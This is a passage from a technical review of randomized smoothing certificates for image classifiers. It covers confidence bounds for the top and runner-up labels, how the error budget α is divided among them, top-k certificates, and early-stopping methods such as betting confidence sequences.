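On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček measured an average certified radius of 0.50 with one bound and 0.61 with two. For comparison, Seferis and colleagues gained only about 0.07 by going from 1,000 votes to 10,000 on another CIFAR-10 network with the same noise level. Voráček also tried splitting α unequally between the two bounds and found no significant effect.

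The gain from a separate runner-up bound depends on how widely the votes scatter. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, point out that Cohen and colleagues based their choice of a single bound on samples of only 100 votes. With 1,000 votes per image, Däubener and colleagues more often found several labels among the votes, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their two-bound procedure improved certified accuracy only slightly, but they tested it with σ of 0.5 or less, and it applied the second bound to only about 30% of inputs.

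### Is half of α enough for each bound?

Cohen and colleagues called it "a little bit tricky" to estimate p_A and p_B while also identifying the top class. Later papers disagree about how to do it. Voráček gives part of α to p_A and the rest to p_B, however many classes there are. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre and colleagues call α/2 erroneous and divide α by the number of classes. Liang also states that α should be divided by the number of classes, but then splits it between p_A and p_B only.

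The obvious worry about α/2 is that nobody knows which label is the runner-up. The most-voted rival may have got its place by luck, and choosing a label by its votes was exactly what made the winner's curse a problem for the top class. For an upper bound, however, this kind of luck is harmless. Voráček's argument is brief, but it becomes a full proof if separate votes have already fixed the guess for the top class:

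1. Call the guessed label a. Among all the other labels, let b be the one with the highest true probability. The operator does not know b, but b depends only on the network and the input, so it does not change with the votes.
2. The lower bound L, computed from a's count at α/2, exceeds a's true probability with probability at most α/2.
3. An upper bound computed from b's count at α/2 would be below b's true probability with probability at most α/2.
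4. The operator instead computes U from the most-voted rival. That rival has at least as many votes as b, and the upper bound never falls when the count rises. U is therefore at least as high as the bound in step 3, and it can be too low only if that bound is too low.
5. By the union bound, L and U are both correct with probability at least 1 − α.
6. If both are correct and L is above U, then a is more probable than b and hence more probable than every other label. It is the top class, b is the runner-up, and the Gaussian theorem gives the radius.

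This proof does not depend on the number of classes, so it uses the same two events for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels as for a classifier with three. It also covers a wrong guess, because a label that is not the top class can have L above U only if one of the two bounds has failed.

The same reasoning works for averaged scores, except that the operator should take the highest upper bound among the rivals. This may not be the bound for the rival with the highest average, because a rival with a slightly lower average can have a higher upper bound if its scores vary more.

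#### What the objection does reach

Delattre and colleagues object that α/2 breaks the Bonferroni correction because of an assumption about the dependence between the intervals. The counts are dependent, since each vote goes to only one label. But the union bound in step 5 holds under any dependence, as stated in the theorem they quote for the correction.

They support the objection with a counterexample based on a multinomial distribution, the distribution of the counts when each vote can go to one of several labels. The appendix describes the counterexample only in words, without probabilities, and the calculation is in linked code. The heading describes α/2 as erroneous, but they compare the corrected level with an unadjusted α. They correctly explain why several intervals at the full α do not hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α, but this does not contradict a proof that uses two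 bounds at α/2.

α/2 is too large in two situations. The first is when someone wants the intervals for all labels to hold at once. Suppose ten labels each have a probability of 0.1, and each gets an upper bound at α/2. At least one of the ten bounds is too low in about 0.5% of runs, five times the permitted 0.1%. A certificate needs only the bound for the strongest rival.

The second situation is when the operator picks the top class from the same votes, as Delattre and colleagues do when they define the full correction. Step 2 then fails, because a is no longer fixed in advance. With the same ten tied labels, the leader's lower bound is above 0.1 in about 0.5% of runs. This rarely produces a false certificate, because the second-placed label's upper bound is almost always higher than the leader's lower bound, so the operator abstains. The two-event proof no longer applies, but using separate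 votes to pick the top class restores it with little extra computation.

#### Naming the runner-up is unnecessary

Däubener and colleagues use a more laborious procedure. They draw 1,000 pilot votes and apply Hung and Fithian's test twice, first to the leader against the second label and then to the second against the third. If both tests succeed, they bound the top two labels at α/2 each, using 100,000 fresh votes (10,000 for one large model). If only the first succeeds, they use 1 − L as the runner-up's bound.

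The test can identify the wrong runner-up, with probability up to α. The upper bound then covers a label that is less probable than the true runner-up, and the radius may be too large. Adding this to the α for the two bounds limits the total error probability to 2α, while the paper states α. The actual excess over α is probably tiny, because the test seldom confuses labels unless their probabilities are close, and then the margin in U usually covers the difference. Using the rival with the most votes in the main sample avoids the problem and works for every input, while the test can identify a runner-up for only 30% of them.

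*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* takes a more cautious approach, reserving half of the error probability for the selected label's lower bound and half for simultaneous upper bounds on all the competitors. If the second half is divided equally among 999 competitors, the example with shares of 45% and 20% gets a radius of 0.30σ. This is valid, but the extra caution has no benefit for a certificate about a single top class.

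### Class partitioning

Delattre and colleagues accept that dividing α by 1,000 is costly, so they reduce the number of bounds by grouping labels. Their class partitioning method works as follows, with the sample sizes from their experiments:

1. Draw 100 pilot votes. The label with the most votes is the guess, the second label gets a bucket of its own, and all remaining labels go into a common bucket.
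2. If the common bucket has more votes than the second label, take out its most-voted label and give it a separate bucket. Repeat until the common bucket no longer has more votes than the second label.
3. Draw 10,000 fresh votes and count them by bucket.
4. Divide α by the number of buckets, including the one for the guess. At this level, compute a lower bound for the guess and an upper bound for every other bucket.
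5. Use the highest of these upper bounds as U.

The method is valid because every rival is in some bucket, and a bucket is at least as probable as any label in it. The highest upper bound therefore covers the true runner-up, whichever bucket it is in. Step 2 keeps the common bucket small because the combined probability of many minor labels could otherwise exceed that of any single rival.

Suppose the pilot votes are 45 for the leader, 20 for the second label, 15 for the third and 20 scattered over other labels. The common bucket starts with 35 votes, more than the second label's 20, so the third label gets its own bucket. That leaves 20 votes in the common bucket, and the process stops with four buckets. If the main sample has the same proportions, bounds at α/4 give a radius of 0.31σ, the same to two decimals as bounds at α/2. If the votes are unanimous, the process uses three buckets,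 and bounds at α/3 give a radius of 3.16σ, compared with 3.17σ at α/2 and 2.99σ at α/1,000.

Partitioning typically produced three to five buckets in the experiments. Delattre and colleagues plotted its results alongside those of the single bound and the full correction over all classes, using 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was strong and the votes were spread out, the full correction did better than the single bound, and partitioning about matched the full correction. When the votes were concentrated, the single bound did best, with partitioning close behind. Between these extremes, partitioning did best. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet, where the full correction divides α by 1,000 instead of 10.

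Partitioning therefore solves the problem it was designed for, but the two-event proof removes that problem. For the same guess and main sample, bounding the most-voted rival at α/2 always gives a radius at least as large as partitioning does, because each bound gets a larger share of α and the most-voted rival never has more votes than the largest bucket. This approach is also simpler, because the pilot votes are needed only to choose the guess.

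### Intervals for all classes at once

Statisticians have older methods for bounding all the probabilities of a multinomial distribution together. The best known, which Leo Goodman published in 1965, gives each label a two-sided Wilson interval, with α divided by the number of classes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still cite Goodman for both bounds in the two-label radius formula.

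Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) rejected Goodman's method in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* because it uses a chi-square approximation that calls for an expected count of at least five for every label. On ImageNet, some labels have probabilities so close to zero that they get fewer than five votes even in a large sample. Jia and colleagues also rejected a later method by Sison and Glaz because its confidence level is approximate and can fall slightly below 1 − α.

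Besides being approximate, a Wilson interval has an upper end that is too high for near-empty labels, which is safe but makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. With 10,000 unanimous votes and 1,000 classes, Goodman's intervals give a radius of 2.82σ, compared with 2.99σ from Clopper–Pearson bounds at α/1,000. Goodman's intervals also give up a finite-sample guarantee to cover all the classes simultaneously, which an ordinary certificate does not require.

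### Certificates for the top k labels

Some certificates depend on more than two labels. A search engine or an image-tagging service may return several labels, and its operator may want to know that the correct one stays on the list. Jia and colleagues define a smoothed classifier that returns the k most probable labels, and they certify that a given label l remains among them.

For l to drop off the list, at least k rivals must overtake it. Take any t of those k rivals. If all of them have overtaken l, their combined probability is more than t times that of l. The Gaussian argument limits how fast a perturbation can raise a combined probability, just as it does for a single label. If P_t is an upper bound on the combined probability at the original input, the label stays on the list for every perturbation shorter than the R that solves

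Φ(Φ⁻¹(L) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ)/t.

Here L is the lower bound for l, and P_t is the sum of the t smallest of the rivals' k highest upper bounds. Each t from 1 to k gives a valid radius, and the operator uses the largest. With k = 1, the equation reduces to the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

For example, suppose l has probability 0.4 and three rivals have 0.2 each, all known exactly. The certified radius is 0.29σ for l staying in first place and 0.42σ (from t = 3) for l staying in the top three. The second radius is larger because an attacker must push all three rivals past l, which is harder than pushing one past it.

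Jia and colleagues compare two ways of getting the bounds. BinoCP bounds only l and gives all the rivals together at most 1 − L. SimuEM computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for every label, with α divided by the number of classes. For BinoCP the best choice is always t = k, and the equation then has a simple solution:

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(L) + Φ⁻¹(k/(k + 1))).

Allowing three labels instead of one adds 0.67σ to the one-bound radius, and allowing five adds 0.97σ. Allowing k labels lowers the threshold for certifying anything from L = 1/2 to L = 1/(k + 1).

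In the experiments, SimuEM did better at small radii and BinoCP at large ones. Jia and colleagues explain that when l has a high probability, 1 − L is already a good bound for the rivals. The division of α also matters most in that case. With 100,000 unanimous votes and k = 3 on ImageNet, BinoCP certifies a radius of about 4.5σ and SimuEM about 4.3σ.

They tested the networks of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5, 100,000 votes per image and SimuEM. At a radius of 0.5, the certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. On CIFAR-10 it was 45.2% for the top label, 58.8% for the top two and 67.2% for the top three.

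SimuEM divides α more finely than it needs to. If l is fixed in advance, the proof for two labels extends to k rivals. Suppose the upper bounds hold for the k rivals with the highest true probabilities. Then the highest upper bound among all rivals is at least as large as the highest true probability among them, the second-highest bound is at least as large as the second-highest probability, and so on down to the k-th. Only those k bounds and the bound for l need to hold, so α/(k + 1) is enough for each. A top-three certificate on ImageNet can use α/4 instead of α/1,000.

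#### When "uncertain" is also an acceptable answer

Däubener and colleagues extend smoothing to a base classifier that votes "uncertain" when its confidence is low. One of their certificates is meant to ensure that the smoothed classifier either keeps its label A or returns "uncertain". It adds the probabilities of A and "uncertain" and compares the sum with the probability of the most likely other label. On CIFAR-10, they report radii up to 20.93% larger than without the uncertain vote.

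Their formula does not support that guarantee for a classifier that returns the single most probable answer. B can have more votes than either A or "uncertain" but fewer than the two combined. Suppose A has probability 0.45, "uncertain" has 0.35 and B has 0.2. The formula gives a radius of 0.84σ. But if the three answers occupy adjacent strips in the order A, "uncertain", B, moving the input just over 0.50σ towards B makes B the most probable answer. The radius is correct only for a classifier that counts votes for A and "uncertain" as one label.

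## Can sampling stop as soon as the votes suffice?

Sampling can stop early if the confidence bound stays valid at every possible stopping point. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only when the number of votes n is fixed in advance.

A fixed number of votes n is too large for some inputs and too small for others. Voráček gives an example of each. With n = 100,000, the first ten votes may already show that an input cannot be certified at the desired radius, so the other 99,990 are wasted. For another input, 100,000 votes may be too few, and the operator cannot draw more and test again because the first test has used up the failure probability α.

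### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

Suppose α is 0.001 and p_A is exactly 1/2, so any lower bound above 1/2 is false. With 10 votes, the Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds 1/2 only if all 10 are for the label, which has probability 1/1,024, or 0.00098. With 14 votes, 13 for the label are enough, and the probability of 13 or more is 15/16,384, or 0.00092. Both probabilities are below α, so either test is valid when used alone.

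Suppose the operator tests after 10 votes and, if that test fails, draws four more and tests all 14. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 votes, 16 pass the first test. Another 10 pass only the second, because their single dissenting vote was among the first ten. The total failure probability is therefore 26/16,384, or 0.0016, which is above α.

Each additional check adds another chance of issuing a false certificate by luck. An operator who checks after each vote and stops at the first success would issue a false certificate in roughly 3% of runs of up to 100,000 votes, thirty times the permitted rate. With no limit on votes, a false certificate would eventually be certain, although it could take astronomically many votes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which is about certifying the reliability of AI agents, describes a common form of this mistake, in which a team watches a dashboard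 and stops when the numbers first look good.

One method that Park and colleagues tested against their own draws up to 10,000 votes in ten batches and stops when a normal approximation predicts that more votes would hardly increase the radius. It then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from the votes drawn. The approximation affects only the decision to stop, as the paper points out, but that decision depends on the votes, so the count no longer follows a binomial distribution with a fixed n, as the bound requires. For label probabilities below about 0.9, the rule also tends to stop sooner when the vote share is high by chance. There are only ten possible stopping points, so the true failure probability is at most 10α, and computing the final bound at α/10 would repair the method. Without that repair, the limit guarantees nothing in the paper's main comparison, where α is 0.25 and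 10α is therefore greater than 1.

### Finding a radius or deciding one

Whether early stopping helps depends on the operator's goal. If the number of votes is fixed and the goal is the largest radius they support, checking early has no benefit. Counting all the votes and computing one bound gives a larger radius than any method that allows for early checks.

Often someone has already chosen a radius r and only wants to know whether the input can be certified at r. Voráček calls this by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. With the one-bound formula, the question becomes whether p_A is above the threshold Φ(r/σ). For σ = 1, the threshold is 0.69 at r = 0.5, 0.89 at r = 1.25 and 0.98 at r = 2.

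Most inputs are far from the threshold and need far fewer than 100,000 votes. In one of Voráček's examples, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. With 1,000 votes, the chance of ending up on the wrong side of the threshold is only about 2 in a billion. Instead of fixing the number of votes, an operator could fix the acceptable error rates and stop sampling once there are enough votes to meet them.

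### Planned looks

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, were looking for ways to offset the cost of ensembles, which run several networks on every noisy copy. Their procedure, CERTIFYADP, first picks a label from a pilot sample, as CERTIFY does, and then tests a given radius in up to s stages. With the four stages they recommend, it runs as follows:

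1. Draw 100 fresh votes and compute a lower bound on the label's probability at α/4. If this bound supports the radius, certify it and stop.
2. Otherwise compute an upper bound from the same votes at β/3, where β is the permitted chance of giving up wrongly. If even the upper bound is too low for the radius, abstain and stop.
3. If neither bound settles the matter, repeat with 1,000 fresh votes, then 10,000, then 120,000. After the last stage, abstain.

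By the union bound, the probability that any of the four lower bounds fails is at most α, so a false certificate is no more likely than with CERTIFY. The procedure gives up early by mistake with probability at most β. The last stage uses 120,000 votes instead of 100,000 to make up for the stricter α/4. When the votes are unanimous, the gap between the bound and 1 is about ln(4/α)/n, so 20% more votes give almost exactly the old maximum radius.

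On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 and an ordinary noise-trained network, this staged procedure used on average one twentieth as many votes as a fixed 100,000. The first 100 votes were enough to decide three quarters of the inputs, and only 3% reached the last stage. For a radius of 0.75, the procedure used about one sixth of the fixed number. That radius is 3σ, which 100 votes cannot certify even if they all agree, so the first stage could only reject inputs.

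Voráček criticises the scheme for always abstaining on inputs that need more votes than the last stage provides, and for splitting α evenly, which weakens the small early tests. He also calls it "only a heuristics". The limit on false certificates is rigorous, but nothing guarantees that the stages are well chosen. An input that needs slightly more than 1,000 votes goes on to a stage that draws 10,000 new ones. Adding stages would make these jumps smaller but leave each stage a smaller share of α.

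### Choosing n from a pilot sample

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, address the first task, finding a radius. They want to use fewer votes without losing more than a chosen amount of radius on any input. Before certification, they compute a table of the smallest number of votes that keeps the loss within this limit for each possible label probability p_A. For each input, a pilot sample gives a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for p_A. They look up both ends of the interval in the table and draw the larger number of votes.

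The chosen number of votes keeps the loss within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee assumes that the vote share equals p_A exactly in both the shorter and the longer run, so it does not account for random variation in the actual votes.

Chen and colleagues' method gives more votes to inputs with high label probabilities, where additional votes increase the radius most. On ImageNet with σ = 1, the standard procedure took 962 minutes, while their method with a loss limit of 0.05 took 250 minutes and used about 26,000 votes per image. Its average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got 26,000 votes. At a radius of 3.5, it certified 13.4% of images correctly, while giving every image 26,000 votes certified none, because that many votes cannot certify a radius above 3.46σ.

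The published algorithm, however, counts the pilot votes again in the final bound, although those votes determined n, and it takes whichever label leads the combined count. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not cover either step. The error is probably small, because the pilot is a small part of most samples, and it is easy to correct. The operator can use the pilot votes only to choose the label and n, then compute the bound from fresh votes, so that the label and n are both fixed before the final count begins.

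### A bound after every vote

A confidence sequence gives the operator an interval after each vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true p. The operator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, or continue after a disappointing result. Because the bounds all hold together, the operator can also keep the highest lower bound so far. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits the idea to Darling and Robbins, who introduced it in 1967. Voráček applied two versions of it to randomized smoothing.

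The first version uses the union bound. An operator could compute a new interval after every vote and give each one a small share of α, but the shares would have to shrink quickly for their sum to stay within α. Voráček instead recomputes the interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ votes, it gets the failure probability

α/(k(k + 1)).

These shares add up to α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms after the first 1 cancel in the sum. They shrink slowly, from α/110 after 1,024 votes to α/272 after 65,536. Between two powers of two, the operator keeps the last interval, which uses more than half of the votes drawn so far.

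Up to a constant factor, the width of this sequence after t votes is at most

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t).

An ordinary interval has the same formula without the ln ln t. No confidence sequence can narrow faster than the rate with ln ln t, because of the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from their true value over an endless series of draws. Testing after every vote, with a steadily shrinking share of the allowed error probability for each test, would replace ln ln t with ln t.

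Doubling is convenient for the proof, but in the experiments Voráček recomputed the interval each time the sample had grown by 10%. The j-th interval's allowed error probability was 5α/((j + 4)(j + 5)), and these probabilities also add up to α.

### Betting against each candidate

Voráček's second method sets up a betting game for each candidate value of p. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each vote, divides all of it between betting that the label will get the vote and betting that it won't. A winning bet on the label pays 1/p times the amount staked, and a winning bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true probability, these odds are fair, and no way of dividing the money changes the expected wealth. If p is wrong, a bettor who divides the money well can make the wealth grow large. The operator therefore rules out every p for which the bettor's wealth has ever reached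 1/α.

In a fair game, the wealth is a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. A martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, a result called Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 1/α. The average wealth over all possible runs is still 1. If a fraction F of the runs reach 1/α, they contribute at least F/α to the average, so F cannot exceed α. The inequality covers all times together, so the operator can check after every vote without splitting α among the checks.

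The guarantee holds for any betting strategy that uses only past votes, but a poor strategy gains money slowly. If the bettor knew the true label probability q, the best long-run strategy would be to stake the fraction q on the label and the rest against it. (The strategy with the highest expected wealth stakes everything on a single outcome, but sooner or later it leads to bankruptcy.) Since q is unknown, the bettor estimates it. If the label has received H of the first t votes, the stake on it for the next vote is

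q̂ = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1).

The added 1/2 keeps the bettor from going bankrupt early. With the raw share, the bettor would stake everything on the label after one vote for it, then lose everything at the first vote against it.

Each vote for the label multiplies the wealth by q̂/p, and each other vote multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). After t votes with H for the label, the wealth is

W(p) = Q/(pᴴ · (1 − p)ᵗ⁻ᴴ),

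where Q is the product of the fractions that the bettor had staked on the outcomes that occurred. Q does not depend on p, so one series of bets serves all candidates at once. The wealth is smallest when p equals the vote share H/t and grows on either side. The surviving candidates therefore form an interval, and the operator can find its ends by binary search.

To decide only whether to certify a radius r, the operator needs one game, against p = Φ(r/σ). When the wealth in that game reaches 1/α, the operator certifies the radius if the vote share is above the threshold and gives up if it is below. The same α covers both kinds of error. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that programmers often make the mistake of recomputing the decision from the current wealth. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α, so a later fall in wealth does not undo the decision.

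The number of votes needed depends on how far p_A is from the threshold. With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.691. A label with probability 0.9 typically needs about 75 votes, but one with probability 0.70 needs roughly 74,000. If p_A is exactly at the threshold, sampling will almost never stop on its own. In practice the operator sets a maximum number of votes and abstains if sampling reaches it, which cannot cause a false certificate.

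Up to a constant factor, the width of the betting interval is at most

√((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t).

This width shrinks more slowly than that of the union-bound sequence, but the difference matters only for very large samples. Voráček found that betting works well in practice and notes that more elaborate betting strategies achieve the optimal rate.

### What the freedom to stop costs

The table shows the drawback when votes are unanimous. It gives the number of votes needed to show that p is above 1/2, and the certified radius, in units of σ, after 1,000 and 100,000 votes.

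| Method | Votes to show p > 1/2 | 1,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, n fixed in advance | 10 | 2.46 | 3.81 |
| Betting | 13 | 2.29 | 3.65 |
| Union bound at doubling sample sizes | 16 | 2.01 | 3.55 |

In the game against p = 1/2, the bettor stakes 1/2 of the wealth on the label for the first vote, then 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and so on. If every vote is for the label, the wealth after each of the first four votes is 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.375. It reaches 660 after twelve votes and 1,270 after thirteen, first exceeding 1/α = 1,000. Staking everything on the label each time would double the wealth with every vote and pass 1,000 after ten, the same number of votes as the fixed test. But the strategy is useless for an open-ended game because a single dissenting vote would leave the bettor with nothing.

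For t unanimous votes, the betting bound is almost exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound with α divided by √(πt), which is about 560 after 100,000 votes. Betting needs about 196,000 unanimous votes to reach 3.81σ, nearly twice as many as the fixed test needs. Betting reduces the radius much less when 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to the label, from 2.29σ to 2.27σ.

The doubling scheme does worst partly because it last computes its interval at vote 65,536. Recomputing the interval each time the number of votes grows by 10%, as in the experiments, raises the scheme's radius for 100,000 unanimous votes from 3.55σ to about 3.60σ.

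### How many votes the sequences save

Voráček compared both sequences with the planned looks of Horváth and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. The table gives the average number of votes needed to decide whether an input can be certified at a given radius. The second network has the same architecture as the first and comes from a separate run of the same training.

| Network | Radius | Betting | Union bound | Planned looks |
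|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| First | 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
| First | 2.0 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 2,206 | 2,665 | 4,150 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 1,665 | 1,674 | 2,266 |
| Retrained | 2.0 | 3,932 | 3,717 | 4,760 |

All three methods use less than a twentieth of the standard 100,000 votes, so most of the saving comes from stopping early, whichever method is used. Betting's largest further saving over planned looks is 73%, at radius 0.5 on the first network. On the retrained network, it saves only 47%, 27% and 17% at the three radii.

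Retraining the network raised the average number of votes used by betting at radius 0.5 from 531 to 2,206, a factor of more than four. No two methods differ by so large a factor on the same network and radius. The average depends heavily on how many inputs lie close to the threshold, since one of them can use as many votes as hundreds of easy ones. The best case in the table is therefore a poor guide to how many votes would be saved on another network.

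The saving in time can be smaller than the saving in votes. At radius 0.5 on the first network, betting took 0.05 seconds per input and planned looks took 0.13, less than three times as long, although planned looks used nearly four times as many votes. GPUs process votes in batches, and the experiments used batches of 100, which suit planned looks. For the sequences, Voráček filled each batch with noisy copies of several undecided inputs.

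Confidence sequences can also serve the purpose of Chen and colleagues' method, with a guarantee that accounts for the scatter of the votes. The operator keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough. To get a two-sided interval for p narrower than 0.02, betting needed 47,215 votes on average, the union bound 49,198 and planned looks 94,900. For a width of 0.01, the two sequences needed just under 200,000 votes each and planned looks needed 768,560.

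### Newer methods

*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) returns to the case of a fixed number of samples. A bettor who has to reach 1/α by a known deadline should bet according to the rounds left and the money still needed, and should stop once the target is reached. Ordinary betting strategies ignore the deadline, so they often end with some money but not enough. Voráček and Orabona prove that a bettor who plays at exactly fair odds and always finishes with either nothing or exactly 1/α rules out the true value with probability exactly α. Any other final amount wastes part of α. Their algorithm is for averages of scores between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of votes, the randomized Clopper–Pearson bound is already optimal.

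Liang's tests with betting intervals used fixed samples of 100 or 500 scores per image. The intervals were therefore wider than necessary, because they allowed for early stopping that the tests didn't use.

Betting on scores can also be slow. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the tighter betting sequences for general bounded data typically lack closed formulas, and that each update takes longer as the history grows. Betting on votes avoids this problem because the wealth depends only on the two counts. Voráček shows how to tabulate in advance, in at most 2N short steps, how many votes rule out a given p for every sample size up to N.

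*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that answer a question many times and take a majority vote. Each distinct answer gets its own betting game, and sampling stops when one game reaches its target. The target depends on the order in which the answers first appeared, so the method doesn't need a pilot sample to choose an answer in advance. The result certifies how often the model gives that answer, but it doesn't certify that the answer would stay the same under a perturbation.

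Two other recent methods save more votes by replacing the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average over inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that takes less compute, calibrated so that, on average, it wrongly approves at most 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 votes each. The test approved 56% with 51 runs of the network, 50 of which were used only to choose the label. Using ordinary smoothing on the images that the test rejected raised the share to 72%, but it also raised the average to 829 runs per image.

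The other is Park and colleagues' prediction network. Preparing its training data takes so many votes that the method uses fewer votes in total than a fixed 10,000 per input only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. It needs about 200,000 inputs to match the totals of the two schemes that vary the number of votes.

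## What does the failure probability cover, and what can invalidate it?

The failure probability α applies to one run of CERTIFY on any one input, even one that does not resemble the training data. But α alone does not limit the chance of at least one error across several runs or inputs, such as a whole test set.

### Many certificates at once

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at α = 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. If the noise is drawn independently for each image, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at the same α, the expected number can be as high as 10, in which case at least one false certificate is almost certain.

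The actual numbers of false certificates are probably much lower. A bound that is slightly too high makes the certificate false only if the smoothed classifier changes its label just inside the reported radius, which requires the base classifier to behave almost like the linear worst case. For inputs with nearly unanimous votes, the probability that the bound is too high is also less than α.

An operator who needs all 500 certificates to be true at once can compute each one with a failure probability of α/500, or two in a million. This lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.65σ, and the radius for 99,000 votes out of 100,000 from 2.29σ to 2.27σ.

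Certified accuracy is a percentage, so a few false certificates matter less. Suppose CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r for Y of m test images. Some of these Y images may not deserve their certificates, but each undeserving image gets one with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality to limit how many do. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy at radius r is at least

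[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)]/(1 − α).

If 245 of 500 images (49%) are certified and α and ρ are both 0.001, the three deductions are 0.0010, 0.0053 and 0.0046. Subtracting them leaves 0.4791, and dividing by 0.999 gives 0.4796. The true count is a whole number, so it is at least 240, or 48%. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher bound. Among 500 independent runs that each fail with probability 0.001, the probability of more than four failures is below 0.001, so at least 241 certificates are true.

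Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for 500 ImageNet images. The curves almost overlapped, so they called the gap negligible and reported uncorrected figures. That is reasonable when α is 0.001, but not at every α. Park and colleagues compare methods at α = 0.25, where their standard smoothing baseline reaches 70.9% on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 images and that α, the same correction guarantees only 59%.

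The correction applies to one radius at a time and only to the images the operator tested. If those 500 images are a random sample from a larger collection, the usual 95% margin of error for the collection is about 4.4 percentage points. That is four times the correction for false certificates, and lowering α does not reduce it.

### Returning a label in use

A deployed system has to estimate the smoothed classifier's label from a limited number of votes, at an input that an attacker may already have altered. This estimate has its own chance of error. PREDICT, the companion procedure to CERTIFY, controls it as follows:

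1. Draw n noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each label.
2. Take the two highest counts and ignore the others.
3. Compute the probability that a fair coin, tossed as many times as these two labels have votes together, would give a split at least this uneven in either direction.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

Using Hung and Fithian's result, Cohen and colleagues prove that PREDICT returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, eleven unanimous votes are enough for PREDICT to return a label. When 100 votes are split between two labels, it returns a label at 67 to 33 and abstains at 66 to 34. It also returns a label when the top two labels have 45 and 15 votes and the other 40 are scattered among other labels, although CERTIFY would abstain because the leader has less than half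 of the votes.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, increasing the votes from 100 to 1,000 cut PREDICT's abstention rate from 12% to 4%. Increasing them from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of correct labels from 65% to 69% and the share of wrong labels from 23% to 30%. Most of the abstentions with 100 votes were therefore on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Using 10,000 votes took 15 seconds per image, a hundred times as long as using 100.

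#### Abstention inside the certified radius

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. With a linear base classifier and a label probability of 0.99, moving the input 2σ toward the decision boundary stays within the radius of 2.33σ but lowers the probability to 0.63. With 100 votes, PREDICT then needs 67 for that label to return it, which happens in about 22% of runs. It abstains in nearly all the others. With 10,000 votes, it almost always returns the label at that distance, and the attacker has to move the input to within about 0.04σ of the boundary to make it abstain in about half of runs.

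Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label keeps a margin over the other labels. The Gaussian theorem implies that the label probability stays at or above q for every perturbation up to σ(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where L is the lower confidence bound. For PREDICT to return the label from 100 votes at least 99.9% of the time, q has to be about 0.80, which reduces the ordinary radius by 0.84σ. With 10,000 votes, q can be about 0.532, and the reduction is only 0.08σ.

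A system can also run CERTIFY on the input it receives, which Zargarbashi and colleagues describe as the standard use of a certificate. If the received input has a certified radius of at least r and the attacker moved the original by less than r, the smoothed classifier gives the original the same label. However, the attack can prevent certification. A perturbation of length r can reduce the radius by as much as r, so the received input is sure to be certified at r only if the original has a radius of at least 2r, plus an allowance for sampling error. Certified accuracy on clean images at radius r can therefore overstate how many attacked images the system will certify.

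### How a correctly computed bound can mislead

The Clopper–Pearson formula returns a number for any count, even when the count does not meet its assumptions.

Repeated noise patterns among the votes for one input can raise the failure probability far above α. If four graphics cards split 100,000 votes evenly but start their random generators from the same seed, only 25,000 of the votes are independent. If the label's true probability is just below the bound that unanimous votes give, the computed bound is then too high in 18% of runs instead of 0.1%.

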